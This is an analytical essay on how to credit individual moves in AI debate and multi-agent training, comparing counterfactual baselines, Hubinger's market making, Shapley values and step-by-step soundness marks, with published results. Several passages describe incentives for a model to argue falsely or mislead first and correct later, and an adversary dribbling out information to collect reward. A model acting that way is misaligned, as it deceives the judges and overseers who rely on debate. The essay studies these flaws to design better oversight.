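Crediting each move for the difference it made makes the updates less noisy. Foerster and colleagues used COMA, a method that assigns credit this way, to train small teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles in four scenarios, while a version with an ordinary baseline, which ignored what teammates were doing at that moment, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

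Debaters normally take turns, so there are no simultaneous actions to hold fixed. COMA's formula then reduces to

$$A(m_t) = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

where $V(h)$ is the expected result if the debaters carry on from history $h$ in their usual way. This is the ordinary advantage in single-agent reinforcement learning, except that $G$ is now a result both debaters share.

### Why deletion misses the elicited reply

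Deletion credits Bob's objection with 0.05, while replay credits it with 0.30, because deletion leaves Alice's reply in the transcript. This is a mistake according to the theory of baselines, because a baseline must not depend on the move it is used to assess. Here the baseline includes a reply that exists only because Bob objected, so his objection raises both the baseline and the score it is subtracted from.

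COMA differs from deletion because it counts later replies in full, even though it holds the other agents' actions fixed. It fixes only the actions taken at the same moment, and $Q$ includes everything that happens afterwards.

Wolpert and Tumer dealt with delayed effects by blanking out a move and everything it influenced, which they called its effect set. For Bob's objection, the effect set includes Alice's reply. Removing both leaves only Alice's opening, after which the judge was at 0.60, so the credit is again 0.30. This requires no new moves. They call the operation "purely 'fictional'" because it does not try to work out how the system would have evolved without the move. In a debate, it means asking the judge for an opinion just before the objection and subtracting that from the final one.

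The shortcut agrees with replay here because Alice has nothing to add when unchallenged. Suppose instead that, without the objection, she would still have used her second turn to explain the guard clause half of the time, and that this explanation would have left the judge at 0.85. The judge would then end at 0.725 on average, so replay would give the objection 0.175, while the shortcut would still give it 0.30. Either number can serve as a training signal, since neither baseline depends on what Bob chose to say, but replay better measures what the objection changed.

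Replaying a debate without a turn also takes far more computation than just deleting the turn, because every later speaker has to produce fresh text. In a debate of six turns, replaying the exchange once without each turn takes 15 new turns and six new verdicts, while deletion takes only the six verdicts. With 100 continuations for each removed turn, the number that Macar and colleagues used for each sentence, replaying takes 1,500 turns and 600 verdicts. That is too many verdicts for a human judge, though a model could give them. But a program can restart a debate between language models at any point, because the state of the debate is mostly text. Foerster and colleagues couldn't do that with StarCraft.

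### What to compare the move with

The choice of stand-in greatly affects how much credit Bob gets, but it has much less effect on what he learns. Suppose he has three options after Alice's opening. He can stay silent, which leaves the judge at 0.60. He can make the false objection, or he can honestly ask what happens with an empty list. Either of these draws out Alice's reply and leaves the judge at 0.90. Suppose that at this stage of training he stays silent 80% of the time and chooses each of the other two 10% of the time.

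| Comparison | Baseline | Credit for the false objection | Credit for the honest question | Credit for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Plain average of the three moves | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Bob's usual policy | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Best other move | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

Depending on which row the designer picks, Bob's credit for the objection ranges from 0 to 0.30, which matters if the credit is meant to state what he deserves. The choice hardly matters for training, because objecting earns 0.30 more than silence in every row. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action.

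The last row breaks that rule, which is harmless here only because two of the moves tie. If the honest question weren't available, objecting and silence would each be the other's best alternative. Their credits would be 0.30 and −0.30, a gap of 0.60 instead of 0.30. Bob would still prefer the same move, but the updates would be the wrong size. Comparing each move with the best of all the moves, including itself, restores a fixed baseline, but then no credit can be positive.

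The honest question scores no higher than the false objection in any row. Both lead to the same result, so changing the baseline can't separate them. Training would favour the honest question only if it left the judge better informed, which may often happen but isn't guaranteed.

The baseline does affect noise in the learning signal. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert compared a fixed default with an average over the agent's moves, called the aristocrat utility. They argued that, under mild approximations, the average gives the clearest signal of any baseline of this type, while the fixed default is easier to compute. In their test, each of 100 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that all received the shared result learned poorly, and agents with the average baseline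 did best. With 1,000 devices, the average baseline beat a simple greedy search by a factor of up to twenty.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, examine the same choice for language models. Their "removal" rule runs the system without the agent, which corresponds to silence. Their "retention" rule redraws the agent's output from its current policy, which corresponds to the usual move. They point out that some systems stop working when an agent in the middle is removed. In debate, Bob has nothing to object to if Alice never gives an opening, but replacing her opening with another of her typical ones always makes sense. They also prove that a badly estimated baseline still leaves the expected update correct, as long as the estimate doesn't use the agent's own output. So a designer could replace most of the replays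 with a learned forecast, and errors in the forecast would add noise to Bob's updates but wouldn't bias them.

### Payments that don't add up

If each move is credited by replaying the debate with silence in its place, the moves get far more credit in total than the exchange achieved. The judge's probability ends at 0.90. Without the opening there is no debate and the probability stays at 0.50, so the opening gets 0.40. The objection gets 0.30. Without the reply the probability stays at 0.45, so the reply gets 0.45. The total is 1.15, although the judge's probability rose by only 0.40.

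The excess arises because the moves depend on one another. The judge reached 0.90 only because all three happened, and each move gets credit for most of that. Ben-Gal and Tong give a minimal case in which two agents achieve nothing alone and 1 together. Removing either loses everything, so each earns 1, and the payments total 2. They proved that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact. An elicited reply is an interaction, so no such set of numbers exists for this debate. The turn-by-turn changes in the judge's probability do add up to 0.40, but they make Bob's objection look harmful. (The Shapley value is an attempt to divide the 0.40 without relying on a single order of moves.)

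The extra 0.75 in credit matters less than it would if credits were money, because nobody has to fund it. Each credit only has to make one move more or less common. The excess becomes a problem if the designer trains on the sum of a debater's credits. In the example, Alice would receive 0.85 for her two turns but only 0.35 for an opening that explained the guard clause at once, so she would gain by withholding the explanation.

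Using each debater's usual policy as the baseline avoids the excess. Each credit is then a change in $V$, and the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added, as they did with the shaping rewards. The total is $G - V(h_0)$, the result minus what was expected at the start.

Suppose that Alice always gives this opening and always answers a challenge, and that Bob behaves as in the table above. The expected result is 0.66 before the debate and after the opening. It rises to 0.90 when Bob objects and stays there when Alice replies. The credits are therefore 0, 0.24 and 0, so Bob's false objection gets all the credit and Alice's excellent reply gets none. This makes sense as a training signal, because Alice already gives the reply every time and has nothing to learn, but it would be a strange way to describe who informed the judge.

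Counterfactual credit can also be too low. Suppose a third debater, Carol, raises the same mistaken objection as Bob. If either keeps quiet, the other still draws out the reply and the judge still ends at 0.90. Each objection therefore gets no credit, although removing both would lower that figure by 0.30. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In Ben-Gal and Tong's version, two agents both write a correct answer, and a router, which selects the answer to use, picks the first agent's 80% of the time. The first agent's contribution is still zero, because the second agent's answer is also correct.

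In training, this partly corrects itself. The judge needs only one of Bob and Carol to object, so if Carol objects with probability $x$, Bob's expected credit for objecting is $0.30(1-x)$. That is only 0.03 when Carol objects nine times in ten, but it rises towards 0.30 as she stops. However, both could gradually stop objecting together while the signal is too weak to notice. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise COMA for treating each agent as an independent unit, and instead replace the actions of whole groups with defaults. Removing Bob's and Carol's objections together would reveal the missing 0.30, but it wouldn't determine how to divide it between them.

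### A market in the judge's final opinion

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a method related to debate that rewards arguments for the difference they make, without needing to know the correct answer. One model, the forecaster, predicts what the judge will think of a yes-or-no question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument designed to change that prediction as much as possible. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the prediction settles. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a probability, and the forecaster is scored on how well it predicted that probability. After training, the developers keep the forecaster to answer questions and discard the adversary.

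If $f_t$ is the forecast after $t$ arguments, the adversary's payment for the next argument is roughly

$$|f_{t+1} - f_t|$$

The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, in which a trader who can influence an event profits most by moving its probability far from the current price. A stable price suggests that no available argument would shift it. The forecast also resembles $V$ in the formulas above, since both estimate how the exchange will end. The main difference is that the adversary's reward uses an absolute value, so it is the same whether the forecast moves towards the truth or away from it, and nobody needs an answer key.

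Suppose, for simplicity, that an inexperienced forecaster matches the judge's probabilities in the example. Bob's objection lowers the forecast from 0.60 to 0.45 and earns the adversary 0.15. On its next turn, the same adversary can point out the guard clause, raise the forecast to 0.90 and earn another 0.45. A better forecaster's estimate already accounts for the judge eventually hearing about the guard clause, so it doesn't fall when the objection arrives, and the objection earns nothing. An objection that someone will later answer therefore earns a reward only while the forecaster doesn't predict the answer.

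The procedure also rewards the guard clause when no objection prompts it. Mentioning the clause straight after the opening raises the forecast from 0.60 to 0.85 and earns 0.25, more than the 0.15 for the false objection. An adversary that maximizes only its next reward would therefore start with the true argument, but one that planned ahead would mislead first and correct itself afterwards, for a total of 0.60. For this reason, Hubinger requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it considers only the current step. Hubinger's own worry was that an adversary without this restriction would release information in tiny pieces to collect more reward. As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes an overseer that checks for planning across steps, and expects this to be easier than checking for planning across whole debates. The procedure also lets each new version of the adversary question and inspect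 the version that wrote an earlier argument, so that it can earn reward by exposing a lie.

There are good reasons for doubt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) notes that market making, like debate, sometimes gives a model an incentive to present misleading arguments. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making requires the judge to reach the right conclusion from the arguments as a whole, while debate only requires the judge to pick the better of two arguments. If each argument can add only two numbers, debate can settle the sum of $N$ numbers in about $\log N$ steps, while market making needs about $N$. Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the forecaster's own answers to smaller sums, but then the judge has to trust those answers without being able to check them.

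Another objection is that training might not settle on the truth at all. If the forecaster states the right answer from the start and never changes it, the adversary gets no reward. The adversary could do better by choosing its arguments at random, so that the forecaster can't predict which ones the judge will see. Hubinger answered that an adversary that takes this into account isn't myopic in the intended sense. That seems right by definition, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a myopic adversary.

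Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the format without the training. They prompted one model to play both roles for up to ten forecasts, stopping early when the last three lay within 0.2 of each other, and compared the accuracy of the first and last forecasts on five tests of factual, commonsense and moral judgement. Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the test. GPT models gained 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost 1.0 on a test about justice, and the two open-weight models among them lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Since no model received a reward, these results don't test the incentive. Some of the gain may also come from having several attempts at each question.

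### Experiments with counterfactual credit

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, used a counterfactual term to train critics, though in debates without a judge. Three generator models independently answer a mathematics problem. Three critics then read all the answers, and each writes its own answer. The system's accuracy is the critics' average accuracy. All six are versions of the same small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 7,500 problems.

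A critic's reward is 2 for a correct answer, plus a length term between −0.5 and 0.5 that favours short correct answers. Its credit, which the paper calls the counterfactual advantage, is

$$A_C = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were right, and $R_{\text{len}}$ is the length term. Leaving length aside, if one generator in three was right, a correct critic gets 1.33 and a wrong one gets −0.67. If every generator was wrong, a correct critic gets 2 and a wrong one gets 0.

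Pulici and colleagues present this as training critics to improve on the generators rather than just reproduce correct answers. But being right is always worth exactly 2 more than being wrong. The generators' accuracy is fixed before the critic writes anything, so it is a baseline in the sense above, and subtracting it can't change what the critic learns in expectation. Any benefit must come from less noise, or from dropping the rescaling of rewards that the standard training method usually applies.

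The results fit this reading. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 41.9%, compared with 39.9% when the untrained model filled all six roles. Critics trained with the standard method instead of the counterfactual term reached 41.1%, and the difference of 0.8 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus, which was 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested. The untrained model managed 18.5%, though, and another model with no special training as a critic managed 19.3%. Nor does this design reward an elicited reply. Each critic earns credit for its own answer, and nobody responds to it. (Other work has rewarded critics for the answer that a second model writes after reading the critique.)

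Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise in training updates. Several copies of a small Llama model, each with its own adapter and instructions, wrote answers to grade-school math problems, and a router picked one answer to be graded. Rewarding each agent for its exact contribution would have cut the noise to 0.37 times its level under a shared reward, but calculating exact contributions requires grading answers that the router didn't pick. When they estimated the contributions from the available grades, the noise was 1.9 times the shared-reward level early in training and 15.4 times later, because the estimate divides by the router's probabilities, which became very small. A modified estimate that mostly avoids the division reduced the noise to 0.73 times the shared-reward level.

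With three agents, even the modified, less noisy estimate did no better than shared reward. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the estimate and by 4.6 points with shared reward, a difference that could easily be chance. With nine agents and a router that picked at random, an estimate of each agent's contribution did better than shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 agents trained on shared reward ended well below where they had started, while none of the 10 trained on their estimated contributions did. Those agents never read one another's answers, so the experiment doesn't test credit for drawing out a reply. It does suggest that the subtraction helps when many agents contribute noise to the same result. A debate usually has two debaters, so changing the baseline would probably matter much less than rewarding Bob for the judge's accuracy instead of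 his own success.

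## The case for dividing credit by the Shapley value

Shapley credits add up to exactly what the exchange achieved, while counterfactual credits can add up to more. In the example, the judge's probability for the correct answer rises by 0.40, and the Shapley value divides that gain among Alice's opening, Bob's false objection and Alice's reply. As before, someone has to know the correct answer to measure the gain.

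Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 for cooperative games, in which any group of players can earn some known amount by working together. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the earnings of those already present. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With $n$ players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

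Here $N$ is the set of all players, $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ earns, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$. In a debate, the players can be the moves, with $v(S)$ as the judge's gain from an exchange containing only the moves in $S$.

### Four axioms

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity (which the paper replaces with linearity, a slightly stronger condition). These axioms suit business partners who share earnings, but some are easier to justify than others when applied to a dialogue.

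Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the whole result, so making a debate longer doesn't by itself add credit. If twenty moves leave the judge's view unchanged, any credit for one of them must be offset by negative credit for others. The result here is measured as a gain over a starting point. This doesn't affect the credits, because subtracting the same starting value from every group's value doesn't change how much any player adds.

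Symmetry requires equal credit for two contributors who would add the same amount to any group. It therefore applies to Bob and Carol, who each received no counterfactual credit because Carol duplicated Bob's objection. With the three debaters as the players, the Shapley value gives Bob and Carol 0.05 each and Alice 0.30. Bob adds 0.30 in only one of the six orders, when he arrives after Alice and before Carol.

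Under the null player axiom, a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets no credit, so pleasantries and filler get none. A repeated argument still gets a share of the original's credit, because it would help a group that lacked the original.

Additivity requires that if a result is the sum of two other results, the credits for it are the sums of the credits for those two. This is convenient when the verdict is an average, as it is with the judge that Kenton and colleagues used, which votes eight times. A designer could work out the credits for each vote separately and then average them. Additivity is harder to defend as fair, but without it the other three axioms allow more than one rule.

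### The example, move by move

The calculation needs a value for every set of moves. The opening alone is worth 0.10, the opening with the objection −0.05, and all three moves 0.40. A set without the opening is worth 0, since there is no claim to attack or defend. (*HiveMind* (2025), a method for improving the prompts of teams of language models, likewise gives 0 to any group of agents that can't produce an output.) The opening and the reply without the objection are worth 0.10, the same as the opening alone, because under replay Alice never writes the reply if Bob doesn't object.

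| Order of arrival | Opening adds | Objection adds | Reply adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, objection, reply | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Opening, reply, objection | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Objection, opening, reply | −0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Objection, reply, opening | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply, opening, objection | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reply, objection, opening | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.150 |

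The opening gets the most credit, 0.175, mostly because of the convention that nothing counts without it. Of that, 0.133 comes from the two orders in which it arrives last.

A second way to reach the same figures shows more clearly where Bob's 0.075 comes from. The opening produces 0.10 by itself. Adding the objection changes the result by −0.15. The remaining 0.45 appears only when all three moves are present. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the moves needed to produce it, so the objection receives half of the −0.15 and a third of the 0.45, which comes to −0.075 + 0.150 = 0.075.

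Deletion changes one input, the value of the opening and reply without the objection. That transcript leaves the judge at 0.85, so the pair is now worth 0.35. Without Bob, the two moves together produce 0.25 more than their separate values, and only 0.20 of the gain still requires all three moves. The objection's share becomes −0.075 + 0.067, or about −0.008, while the opening gets 0.217 and the reply 0.192. Switching from replay to deletion therefore turns Bob's modest reward into a slight penalty. The axioms don't determine which counterfactual is right, because both sets of credits satisfy all four. They govern how to divide $v$, and the designer chooses between replay and deletion when defining $v$.

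Formal work on argumentation faces the same limit. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) studies networks of arguments that support or attack one another, in which a formula gives each argument a numerical strength. Shapley credits account for the whole change in a conclusion's strength under every formula the paper examines, whereas credits based on gradients (the effect of a tiny change in each argument) can miss contributions under some of them. This is an advantage, but such a graph contains only arguments already made and doesn't show which of them would have gone unsaid without another.

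### Moves or debaters

The players could also be the debaters. Alice alone is worth 0.10, Bob alone 0, and the two together 0.40. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses Shapley values to help self-interested language models share a joint reward, handles the two-agent case by averaging what each agent adds over the two possible orders of arrival. Here Bob adds nothing if he arrives first and 0.30 if he arrives second, so he gets 0.15. Alice adds 0.10 if she arrives first and 0.40 if she arrives second, so she gets 0.25.

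Bob's share has doubled, although the exchange is the same. When Alice's two moves count separately, she gets two of the three equal shares of the gain that requires all three moves. Because credit depends on how moves are counted, a debater also has a reason to split one objection into several. Grouping moves is also more practical. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) points out that treating several arguments as one player leaves fewer combinations to evaluate. In this example there are four instead of eight.

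The choice also affects when Bob would object. Suppose again that Alice, who is right, answers well with probability $q$, and that Bob earns 0 if he stays silent.

| Players and counterfactual | Bob's credit if Alice answers | Bob's credit if she doesn't | He gains by objecting when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters, replay | 0.15 | −0.075 | $q$ is above 1/3 |
| Moves, replay | 0.075 | −0.075 | $q$ is above 1/2 |
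| Moves, deletion | −0.008 | −0.075 | never |

Only the version with debaters as players gives Bob the same threshold as the judge, one third. Because Bob contributes no value without Alice, his Shapley value is always half the counterfactual credit he would get for the same behaviour, and halving all his credit doesn't change which choice is best for him. The Shapley value therefore gives Bob the same incentives as counterfactual credit in a two-person debate.

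Dividing credit by the Shapley value improves Alice's incentives. When she received the sum of the counterfactual credits for her separate turns, she was rewarded for withholding the guard clause until someone challenged her. Under the Shapley value, if she withholds it, she gets 0.25 when she is treated as a single player, or 0.325 when her two moves are treated as separate players. If she explains it in her opening, Bob stays silent, the judge reaches 0.85, and she gets 0.35. This gives her a reason to explain it at once, even though the judge would have reached 0.90 if she had withheld it. Alice gets more credit from all of a smaller gain than from part of a larger one, which is a small example of a general conflict between fair credit and good incentives.

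### Orders that could not happen

Alice can't answer an objection before Bob has made it, yet half of the orders in the table have the reply arriving before the objection. Faigle and Kern proposed a version of the Shapley value for such cases in 1992. As Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015), in *Power measures and solutions for games under precedence constraints*, describe it, some players may enter only after certain others, and the value averages over the orders that respect this:

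$$H_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi_D|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_D} m_i^{\pi}$$

$\Pi_D$ is the set of admissible orders, and $m_i^{\pi}$ is what player $i$ adds on arrival in the order $\pi$. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) gives an example in which one player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a matching pair has value. The ordinary Shapley value gives the player with the left glove two thirds of the total. If one of the other two is not allowed to arrive first, four of the six orders remain, and the left-glove player's share falls to one half.

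If every move in a debate must answer the one before it, only one order is admissible: opening, objection, reply. The average over that single order is the first row of the table, so each move gets credit for the immediate change it makes, and Bob loses 0.15 for the objection whether or not Alice has a good answer. He would therefore never object to a right answer, though he would still earn credit for a valid objection to a wrong one, because that immediately brings the judge closer to the truth.

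The result follows from the axioms. Faigle and Kern keep efficiency, linearity and the null player property but replace symmetry with hierarchical strength. Under this axiom, when a group produces something only once it is complete, the members share it in proportion to the number of admissible orders in which each arrives last. In a strict chain the latest move always arrives last, so Alice's reply gets the entire 0.45 that needed all three. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for a market in data used to adapt AI models, makes the same contrast between ordinary Shapley credit, which splits a joint gain equally among everyone it required, and the ordered version, which gives it to the contributors at the frontier of the serving order.

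The objection earns positive credit in only two of the six orders, and both are impossible because they put the reply before the objection that draws it out. Without the impossible orders, the objection gets no reward for drawing out the reply, which is awkward for a rule meant to reward elicitation.

A defender of the ordinary value can answer that an order of arrival is a device for averaging over sets of moves, not a history of the debate. The only fact those two rows rely on is that the opening and reply are worth 0.10 without the objection, which a designer can check by replaying the exchange. I think this answer is mostly right, and it fits a model in the literature. Algaba and colleagues distinguish precedence constraints from permission structures, in which every group still has a value but a player can contribute only if those above it are present. Replay treats Alice's reply exactly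 this way. Bob therefore earns 0.075 if the reply's dependence on the objection is built into the values of the sets, and loses 0.15 if it is built into the orders. A designer who wants to reward elicitation should build it into the values. Requiring only that the opening come first leaves the objection at 0.075, but lowers the opening's credit to 0.10 and raises the reply's to 0.225.

The answer doesn't justify the claim that 0.075 is Bob's fair share. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites a theorem of Weber's that if a monotonicity condition replaces symmetry, the rules allowed are exactly the weighted averages over orders, with any choice of weights. In the example, these rules can give the objection anything from −0.15 to 0.30, and each divides a total of exactly 0.40. Symmetry leads to 0.075 by weighting all the orders equally, including those that couldn't happen.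 That seems a weak basis for judging what Bob deserves, though it may be good enough for a training signal that only needs the right sign.

One could also keep the strict order and train Bob on the credit for later moves as well as for his own. His objection would then receive −0.15 + 0.45 = 0.30, which is the same as its counterfactual credit.

### Estimating the value

Three moves form only eight possible sets, so the exact calculation is easy. A debate of six turns has 64 sets, and one of sixteen turns has 65,536. The judge has to read each set, and replay also requires new turns for each one.

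The usual remedy is sampling. A program draws a random order, adds the moves one by one, records what each contributes, and averages over many draws. In 2021 work on StarCraft, Li and colleagues sampled this way to reduce the computation from factorial to polynomial in the number of agents. A trained network estimated the results, so they could also avoid rerunning the battles.

Sampling reduces precision. Across the orders in the table, the objection's contribution ranges from −0.15 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Estimating its average with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 280 random orders. In a debate of sixteen turns, each order passes through fifteen incomplete sets, so one debate would need roughly 4,200 replays, and more if the replays' results vary randomly.

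Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, a method for training language models in social conversation, use a cheaper technique called KernelSHAP. It fits a weighted regression in which the credits of the utterances in a set should add up to that set's value. The weight on a set of size $|S|$ is

$$w_S = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

which is largest for sets that contain almost nothing or almost everything. For a dialogue with 16 utterances by the trained agent, they report sampling 98 sets and playing each out twice, or 196 simulated dialogues. (Their stated formula, $12n+2$ sets, would give 194 sets.) Scoring 7,500 training episodes and training a reward model on the scores took about 20 hours on two GPUs. That model then predicts the credits, so the reinforcement learning itself, another 56 hours, needs no further Shapley calculations.

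A judged debate could borrow this arrangement, but it would be weakest on the small sets that the regression relies on most. The ninth turn of a debate, shown without the first eight, may refer to things nobody has said, and a judge's reaction then wouldn't be good evidence about the original exchange.

### Training with Shapley credit

None of the systems that train on Shapley credit, or something close to it, is a debate before a judge. They differ in what happens to later moves when an earlier one is removed, which is the point that matters most for Bob.

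Of these systems, SAVOIR comes closest to rewarding elicited replies. Its players are one agent's utterances in role-played negotiations and other encounters. Removing an utterance also removes the partner's response, and two models then continue the dialogue from what remains. If Bob were the trained agent, his objection and Alice's reply would be removed together, and his objection would get the whole 0.30 because her moves aren't players. But SAVOIR's measure of success has little to do with truth. It combines the agent's private goal, such as a good sale price (weighted 0.5), the relationship with the partner (0.3) and the exchange of knowledge (0.2).

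Feng and colleagues also rescale the credits within each dialogue to run from 0 to 10. In their worked example, credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 for four utterances become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The least useful utterance always gets 0, whether it helped a little or did harm. So the training signal no longer adds up to the result, and it loses the sign of each credit, which Bob would need to choose between objecting and staying silent.

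A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way and tested on 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goal. An earlier method, which asks a language model to divide the final score among the utterances, scored 6.68. Without the Shapley division, the new method scored 6.89, and without playing out the dialogues, it scored 6.96. The 6.96 is hard to interpret because, as the paper describes that variant, every set of utterances has the value of the complete dialogue, so no utterance would add anything. With a stronger partner, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage over the earlier method was smaller, at 6.64 to 6.54.

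Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide credit among the successive actions of a single agent. To value a set of actions, they redraw those actions from the agent's usual policy. They keep the other actions for as long as the situation matches the original, then let the agent choose new actions once it doesn't. This replay reuses the same chance events where it can, so luck partly cancels out of the comparison. They prove that training on these credits in place of the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. The credits add up to the actual result minus the result with every action redrawn, and that second result works as a baseline because it doesn't depend on which actions the agent chose.

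That theorem doesn't extend to a debate. A single agent collects all the credits, so it maximises their sum, while Alice maximises only her own share. Her fuller opening shows that maximising her share doesn't always maximise the sum.

The experiments used small artificial tasks. In one, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to a branch where the reward is a coin toss, with 98 irrelevant steps along the way. Several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or better without added noise, but it beat all of them when noise was added. It then needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it used less simulation overall even though each episode took twice as much. In another task, the agent had to make every choice in a chain correctly while resisting shortcuts. Only the Shapley method, combined with a scheme for replaying important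 stretches of experience, coped with chains longer than ten steps. It still got worse on the longest chains, because redrawing several actions at random almost always breaks the chain, and the comparison then reveals little. It also lost its advantage there when total simulation was counted. A long debate in which each argument rests on the previous ones would probably have the same problem.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay for teams of language models that would suit a debate better. It keeps the original transcript up to the removed agent's first turn, replaces that agent's turns from then on with a fixed default such as silence, and has the other agents write their later turns again. In the running example, this yields the 0.15 for Bob and 0.25 for Alice. Another model then labels each message by whether it advanced its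 author's overall contribution, and the method uses these labels to divide the author's credit among the messages. The proposal is theoretical and has not been tested in experiments.

Other systems use deletion. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, in which a planner hands subtasks to worker agents that search and use tools. Although the name refers to Shapley credit, a worker's credit comes from a single deletion, which checks whether the final answer is still correct with that worker masked. Bob's credit would be 0.05 under this rule. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner therefore earns a reward for the useful work its instructions draw out and loses nothing when they draw out harmful work.

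Each agent in SHARP also receives a reward for the team's final answer and another for valid tool calls. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on a test of multi-step questions was 47.0% without the individual credits, 47.6% with credit for the planner alone, 48.0% with credit for the workers alone, and 50.8% with both. The share of worker calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. These results support giving agents individual credit, but they don't test the Shapley value, because SHARP never averages over groups.

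The most direct comparison of credit rules comes from He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. Groups of four small Qwen models searched software documentation for contradictions that the experimenters had planted. The group's answer was the combined list of everything its members reported, and the score was F1, which balances the share of contradictions found (recall) against the share of reports that were correct (precision). After 40 training steps, the rules had produced very different groups:

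| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each member's own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| The group's result, shared by all | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

The paper's example of the rules explains the pattern. It uses a simpler score that adds 0.25 for each true finding and subtracts 0.0625 for each false one. One member reports two true findings, another repeats one of them and adds a false one, and the last reports three false ones. The group's score is 0.25. A shared reward gives all three members 0.25, including the one whose findings were all false. Shapley credit gives them 0.375, 0.063 and −0.188 respectively, because it splits credit for the repeated finding between the two members who reported it and penalizes each false finding only in the score of the member who reported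 it. The improvement was smaller in groups of eight, where precision rose from 33.9% to 49.7% but F1 only from 19.5% to 20.1%.

This is good evidence for Shapley credit when a result consists of separate claims. It is weaker evidence about elicitation, because the calculation removes a member's own reports but keeps everyone else's, even those that built on the missing member's messages. He and colleagues added a separate rule to compensate, which passes half of each positive share to the members whose messages the report's author cited. This rule is the part of the method that could reward Bob for provoking Alice's reply. They tested it in a version of the task where each member could open only some of the documents. F1 rose by 3.0 points with the rule and by 2.5 without it, a difference well within the noise.

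## The case for judging each step on its own soundness

Verdict-only reward, counterfactual credit and the Shapley value all score Bob's objection by its effects. The alternative is to ask only whether the objection is true. Bob's objection is false, so he gets a bad mark, even though it led Alice to explain the guard clause.

Judging each step on its own soundness has large practical advantages. A judge can mark Bob's step as soon as he makes it, without replaying anything. Marking a step can also be much easier than settling the debate. For example, a judge can run Alice's function on an empty list but not on every possible input.

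The mark for soundness also doesn't depend on Bob's opponent. Under counterfactual credit, the same false objection is worth −0.15 against an Alice who can't answer it and 0.30 against one who can. If Bob never noticed the guard clause, he earns the 0.30 by luck. Models that work alone can also reach a right answer through an error. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that looked at a picture of two south poles facing each other, mistook one for a north pole, concluded that the magnets attract, and still chose the right option. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce the misreading.

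Lightman and colleagues also argue that judging each step is safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a reward for results is a proxy that a model may learn to exploit. This matters in self-play, where one model argues both sides. If Bob learns that false statements are rewarded when they turn out well, so does the model that later answers people's questions.

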